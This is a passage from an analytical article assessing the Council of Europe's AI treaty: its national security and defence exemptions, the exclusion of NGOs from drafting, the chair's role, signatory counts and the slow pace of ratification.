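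So the vague duty on companies has at least led one government office to look for gaps in Swiss law. It is still unknown whether Switzerland will fill them. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by BAKOM, the communications office where Schneider works, the government ordered two pieces of work in February 2025, both due by the end of 2026. The justice ministry was to lead the drafting of legal changes for public consultation, covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The communications ministry was to lead on a plan for non-binding measures, such as industry agreements.

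The Swiss government has not yet published its consultation draft. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported that on 28 October 2026 the government took note of progress and kept to its two-part approach of binding law and voluntary commitments. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported that the consultation on the binding measures is now due in spring 2027. But the communications office has published a survey of sector-specific rules and a toolkit to help companies and trade associations write voluntary AI codes.

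### National security and defence

The signatories of the open letter also demanded that negotiators reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. AlgorithmWatch's press release *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI* gave examples of what a government might include under national security: facial recognition in public places, AI at the border and the scanning of social media profiles.

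The Conference of International NGOs (CINGO) had set out the legal argument in a paper for the talks, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*. The paper starts from the fact that human rights treaties already make room for national security. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict certain rights to protect national security if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The UN's covenant on civil and political rights contains similar provisions. A security service with a good reason to scan social media can therefore justify doing so under the ordinary rules and doesn't need an exemption. CINGO wanted the AI treaty either to leave out national security or to mention it only as a ground for restrictions of this kind.

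Some had replied that an exemption would do no harm, because the European Convention would apply anyway. CINGO pointed out that that convention would not apply to Canada, Japan or the United States, which were among the countries the new treaty was supposed to attract.

The governments kept the exemption but attached a condition. Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the convention to activities "related to" the protection of its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. PACE had proposed exempting only activities "necessary" to protect national security or defence. A file on everyone who attended a peaceful protest might well be related to national security, but a government would find it much harder to show that it was necessary.

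The condition has some value. The UN covenant binds Canada, Japan and the United States, so even outside Europe a security service would still be subject to human rights law. The exemption removes the convention's own duties. Suppose a security service's software scans a student's posts and flags her as a threat. In Norway she could still argue that this violated her right to private life. But the convention would not require Norway to document the software, assess its risks before use or give her information about it, and without these safeguards she might never learn enough to bring a case.

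The national security exemption covers companies that work for a security service as well as the service itself. According to the explanatory report, the convention still applies to ordinary police work unless national security interests are at stake. But the treaty does not define national security, so each government has a good deal of freedom to decide what the term covers.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty entirely. PACE wanted to delete this paragraph. The defence exemption has a better explanation than the security one, because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside the organisation's competence. Babická and Giacomin reply that human rights apply in defence matters too. The European Convention on Human Rights has a special article on wartime, which would be pointless if that convention did not apply then. They also worry that military technology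 is often later put to civilian use. The AI convention would then cover it, but its makers would already have designed it without regard to the treaty.

Schneider told ANSA that security exemptions are "sensitive but sometimes necessary", even in democratic societies. He could hardly have taken a side in public, because he was in the middle of the talks and some of the pressure for exclusions came from within Europe. Babická and Giacomin write that the European Commission lobbied to exclude systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, in line with the AI Act. But his answer defends the idea that security sometimes justifies limits on rights, which the NGOs had already accepted. They wanted governments to justify each limit. Schneider did not explain to ANSA why the treaty should excuse a security service from documenting its software and assessing the risks, which it could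 do in secret.

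## Did the flexible text win wider membership?

Schneider defends the loose wording mainly by arguing that stricter wording would have kept out countries on other continents. He notes that most AI systems come from outside Europe. A treaty based on European instruments, above all the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, would have given governments elsewhere little reason to join. Europe would then have remained a "closed club", as he told Swissinfo in the last weeks of the talks. The wording therefore had to suit other cultures and legal systems.

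Schneider was right that other governments would have resisted a more European text. Fairchild, the Canadian delegate, told EuroDIG that Canada had no interest in a European body of law when it signed an international treaty. According to the EuroDIG transcript, he had often argued this in the negotiating room, which did not always please the European Commission. Mauricio Gibson of the British science and technology department made a similar point at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, saying that too much prescription would have made it hard for many countries to join (Digital Watch, *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights*, 2024). Britain belongs to the Council of Europe, so the pressure for flexible wording also came from within Europe.

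The argument's starting point is weaker, because a state can regulate a foreign AI system where people use it. The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that sell in the EU, and a purely European treaty could have required a Norwegian city to assess its benefits software wherever the software came from. Such a treaty would have had less influence over how companies design and test systems before exporting them. It would also not have protected people in Canada or Uruguay, which is perhaps a better reason for a global treaty than the one Schneider gave.

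### "Half a loaf"

Fairchild defended the result more bluntly than Schneider. He told EuroDIG that half a loaf was better than none, and that getting a treaty is sometimes more important than getting the language right. This treaty had to be equally pleasant, or equally unpleasant, to everyone who might sign it. Hernández Ramos agreed, particularly about companies. He said the EU countries already had the AI Act, and a general commitment from countries such as Canada, Israel and the United States was better than nothing.

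This is a good argument if the alternative was no treaty. But governments could have written a stricter treaty for fewer countries. People in the EU might have gained little from it, because the AI Act already protects them. It would have done more for people in European countries outside the EU, such as Albania or Switzerland. They bear much of the burden of wording meant to attract the United States. However, some of their governments, including the Swiss and the British, also wanted flexible wording and might have refused a stricter text.

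### Who wanted a global treaty?

Swissinfo objected that the CAI's terms of reference did not call for as many signatures as possible. Schneider replied that the negotiating partners wanted a treaty attractive to countries in every region. He had written this on the committee's website, and nobody had contradicted him.

Hoxtell (2025) provides better evidence of agreement than silence does. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, he assessed the treaty for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin. He reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, considered broad participation more important than an ambitious text. They could do so because they knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy their obligations under the treaty. Four of his seven interviewees were a government negotiator, a Commission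 representative and two members of the CAI's bureau, so his account relies heavily on insiders. Still, it supports Schneider by indicating that he was hardly alone in wanting a treaty for the whole world.

### NGOs outside the room

Schneider defended the closed drafting group partly by citing the delegates' comfort. He also told Swissinfo that delegates had to be able to convince their governments that they had given everything in the negotiations. Officials gave Hoxtell two more practical reasons: a group of states would work faster, and negotiating positions had been leaking.

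It is less clear who insisted on the closed group. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, writes that the committee excluded NGOs from drafting at the request of the United States. Hoxtell, by contrast, found that the Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU countries sided with Britain and the United States. In both accounts governments demanded the closed group, though Schneider defended it in public.

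In his slides, Schneider says that observers commented and proposed text "until the very last day of negotiations". That is true of the plenary meetings, and they won some changes. Hoxtell credits civil society groups with the risk and impact assessments in Article 16 and with the condition that exempted national security activities must comply with human rights law. But the drafting group's documents were classified, so NGOs could not properly consult their members about them. They also had little time to comment, and often had to repeat written comments aloud to make sure the committee had noticed them. Hoxtell thinks excluding NGOs from the drafting group went against the CAI's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society. Schneider explains why governments wanted to bargain in private, but not why NGOs had so little time to review the resulting drafts.

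### Did the chair favour Washington?

The anonymous complaints that Schneider had promoted American arguments are hard to test. He called himself a moderator and told Swissinfo that, when in doubt, he would rather put one more amendment into the document, even if he was sure it would fail. That would be fair to every delegation, but it would also give a persistent observer such as the United States plenty of opportunities to propose changes.

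Swissinfo reported a more solid reason for suspicion, which was that the Swiss delegation supported the American-backed opt-in for companies. Schneider's own government thus agreed with Washington on the most disputed question of the talks, though this doesn't prove bias, since a chair does not speak for his country's delegation. Euractiv also suggested that a diplomatic success would help Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister, to become Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Schneider replied that he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years and that Berset probably wouldn't recognise him. Berset did get the job later in 2024, but that isn't evidence of how Schneider ran the meetings.

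The outcome of the talks is better evidence, and it is mixed. Hoxtell says the United States and the Commission together dominated the negotiations. The Commission deliberately slowed them down until November 2022, when the EU governments gave it a mandate. The Americans strongly influenced the rules for companies. US officials said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including by contractors, because Congress had given them no authority over other companies. Javadi thinks they might have walked out if the other negotiators had insisted on more.

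The United States, however, lost on national security. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover it because any country can apply to join, and they thought governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, would stay out if joining meant accepting rules on their security services. The Commission had no mandate to include national security, and the Americans eventually gave way. One of Hoxtell's sources for this was a civil society representative, who had no obvious reason to make the United States look good. So the exemption that the NGOs attacked owes more to European governments than to the American government that Schneider supposedly served.

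### Ten signatories or 36 countries?

Schneider says in his slides that 36 countries signed on the first day. The official list shows only ten signatories for that day, because the EU appears on it once, while Schneider counted each of the EU's 27 members. His method is a reasonable way to count the countries where the treaty could have some effect, since the EU has declared that the convention will apply throughout its territory, within the limits of EU powers. By that method the total is now 47, though no EU country has signed for itself.

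The Dutch government's database page for the Council of Europe convention, in its version of 23 October 2026, lists 21 signatories. Fifteen of them are Council members outside the EU. The treaty has done well in that group of 19 countries, where only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

The other signatories, besides the EU, are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, which all helped to negotiate the text. The other six non-members at the talks (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) have not signed, and neither has any country outside Europe that did not take part. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), a notice for the treaty's second anniversary, cites the 21 signatures as a sign of "global reach". The five countries, on three continents, give the treaty some reach beyond Europe, but no African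 country has signed.

Growth outside Europe has also stopped for now. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 and Uruguay in September. The database's change log for the treaty then records Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and, in June 2026, Albania, all Council of Europe members.

Flexible wording was probably necessary to get the American signature, given what US officials told the other delegations, but it has not been enough elsewhere. At the forum in December 2024, Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs, Brendan Dowling, praised the treaty for setting clear principles without being "overly onerous or prescriptive". A Turkish official, Işıl Selen Denemeç, called a binding international instrument essential. Neither country has signed. Perhaps their reasons are domestic and have little to do with the text. If so, a stricter text might not have lost as many countries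 as its opponents feared.

### The American signature

Schneider's argument depends more on which countries join than on how many. If the aim is to involve the countries where companies build AI, US membership matters more than that of many small states.

US ratification was always doubtful, because it requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate as well as the president's approval. Swissinfo called these hurdles almost impossible to clear. Schneider said he didn't know whether the Americans would even sign, but that a signature would send a strong signal and that their involvement in the negotiations was important for other countries in any case.

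The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. In December 2024, a few weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Allison Peters of the State Department told the forum that the treaty's priorities had support in both parties and would outlast the change of government. The signature still formally stands, but Hoxtell's government interviewee thought it highly unlikely that the Trump administration would ratify. Trump has also revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which mainly governed federal agencies and which the American negotiators had used as a model for their position.

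Schneider's claim that American involvement helps even without ratification is harder to judge. Canada and Japan both signed three weeks after Trump's inauguration, so they evidently did not need to be sure of American support. Japan's representative had said in December that his government was already speeding up its preparations to sign. Perhaps neither country would have signed a treaty that the United States had not helped to write, but both had their own reasons for wanting flexible wording. A signature without ratification does not oblige the American government to make companies document or test their systems. Unless the United States ratifies, the treaty places no binding duties on the country that mattered most to the argument for a global text.

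### Why the treaty is not yet in force

The official list contradicts reports on some websites that the convention is already in force. It shows no ratification by Britain, France or Norway, and France has not signed in its own right. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) named all three among the ratifying states in an August 2025 update, which gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force.

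The EU is the only signatory that has ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, and the EU completed ratification at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. Norway, Britain, Iceland and Japan would be enough, for example.

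Three months must then pass, so even if four countries ratified this month, the convention could not take effect before March 2027. Switzerland is unlikely to be among the first to ratify, because it does not plan to consult on its draft law until next spring.

Slow ratification does not by itself mean failure, and the AI convention is only a little over two years old. Schneider likes to compare it with the Council's cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004 under the same requirement of five ratifications. The United States ratified that treaty in 2006, so the Senate sometimes approves the Council's treaties. At the December 2024 forum, Schneider said that more than a hundred countries, many more than had joined the cybercrime convention, were in contact with the Council of Europe and borrowing at least parts of the AI convention. But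 governments had a practical reason to join the older treaty, because it helps their police obtain electronic evidence from abroad. Under the AI convention, governments mostly agree to restrain themselves and get less in return.

### What Schneider expects now

In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Schneider announced that Switzerland would host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) calls the convention a framework for every country that values human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and hopes it will enter into force soon. He describes its principles as simple and clear, and says the leeway it leaves would let countries with different legal systems make their rules "interoperable", meaning compatible without being identical.

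Compatible rules are a more modest aim than common protection. Governments can achieve them partly by borrowing from the convention without joining it, as many have done with the cybercrime treaty. But compatibility is harder to check than a list of ratifications. If one Party requires companies to explain automated decisions and another accepts a voluntary code, their rules may not be compatible in any way that would help a rejected job applicant.

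Schneider seems aware that persuading governments has become harder. In *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, the interviewer suggested that Trump's return had shifted the global debate from avoiding risks to a race for investment. Schneider answered that the geopolitical situation had already changed before then, and that Switzerland must "find new convincing arguments" for why everyone does better when everyone follows certain rules.

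Hoxtell is more pessimistic about the treaty's reach, though he expected it to get enough ratifications to enter into force. He advised the EU to ratify quickly, which it did six months later. He also noted that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea had shown interest in becoming observers, but none of them has signed. He thinks the flexible text will last longer and appeal to more governments than a strict one, but do less for the people it is supposed to protect. That trade-off makes sense only if those governments join. He warned that without ratifications by major countries outside Europe, the convention could become a purely European instrument "with global aspirations but little legitimacy", and he considered this more likely in late 2025 than when the negotiations began.
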